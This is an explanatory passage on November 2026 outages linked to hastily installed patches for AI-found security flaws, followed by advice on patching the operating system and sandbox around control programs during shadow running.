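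AI had a less direct part in the outages of November 2026. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reports that a spokesperson for US Senator Mark Warner's team said badly installed patches were linked to failures at banks and in an internal National Security Agency system. AI had found the security flaws faster than staff could safely fix them. But Hanna and Muldowney point out in *Why is Everything Breaking?* that officials blamed newly installed fibre-optic cable for the nationwide halt to US flights in the same week.

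Delaying a security patch for shadow running gives attackers time to exploit a known flaw. New control programs can usually wait; a city, for example, can keep its old signal program for another month with little harm. Because the operating system and the sandbox around the program will need urgent patches, operators should decide in advance which stages they may shorten for such a patch, and rehearse its rollback on the test controller.
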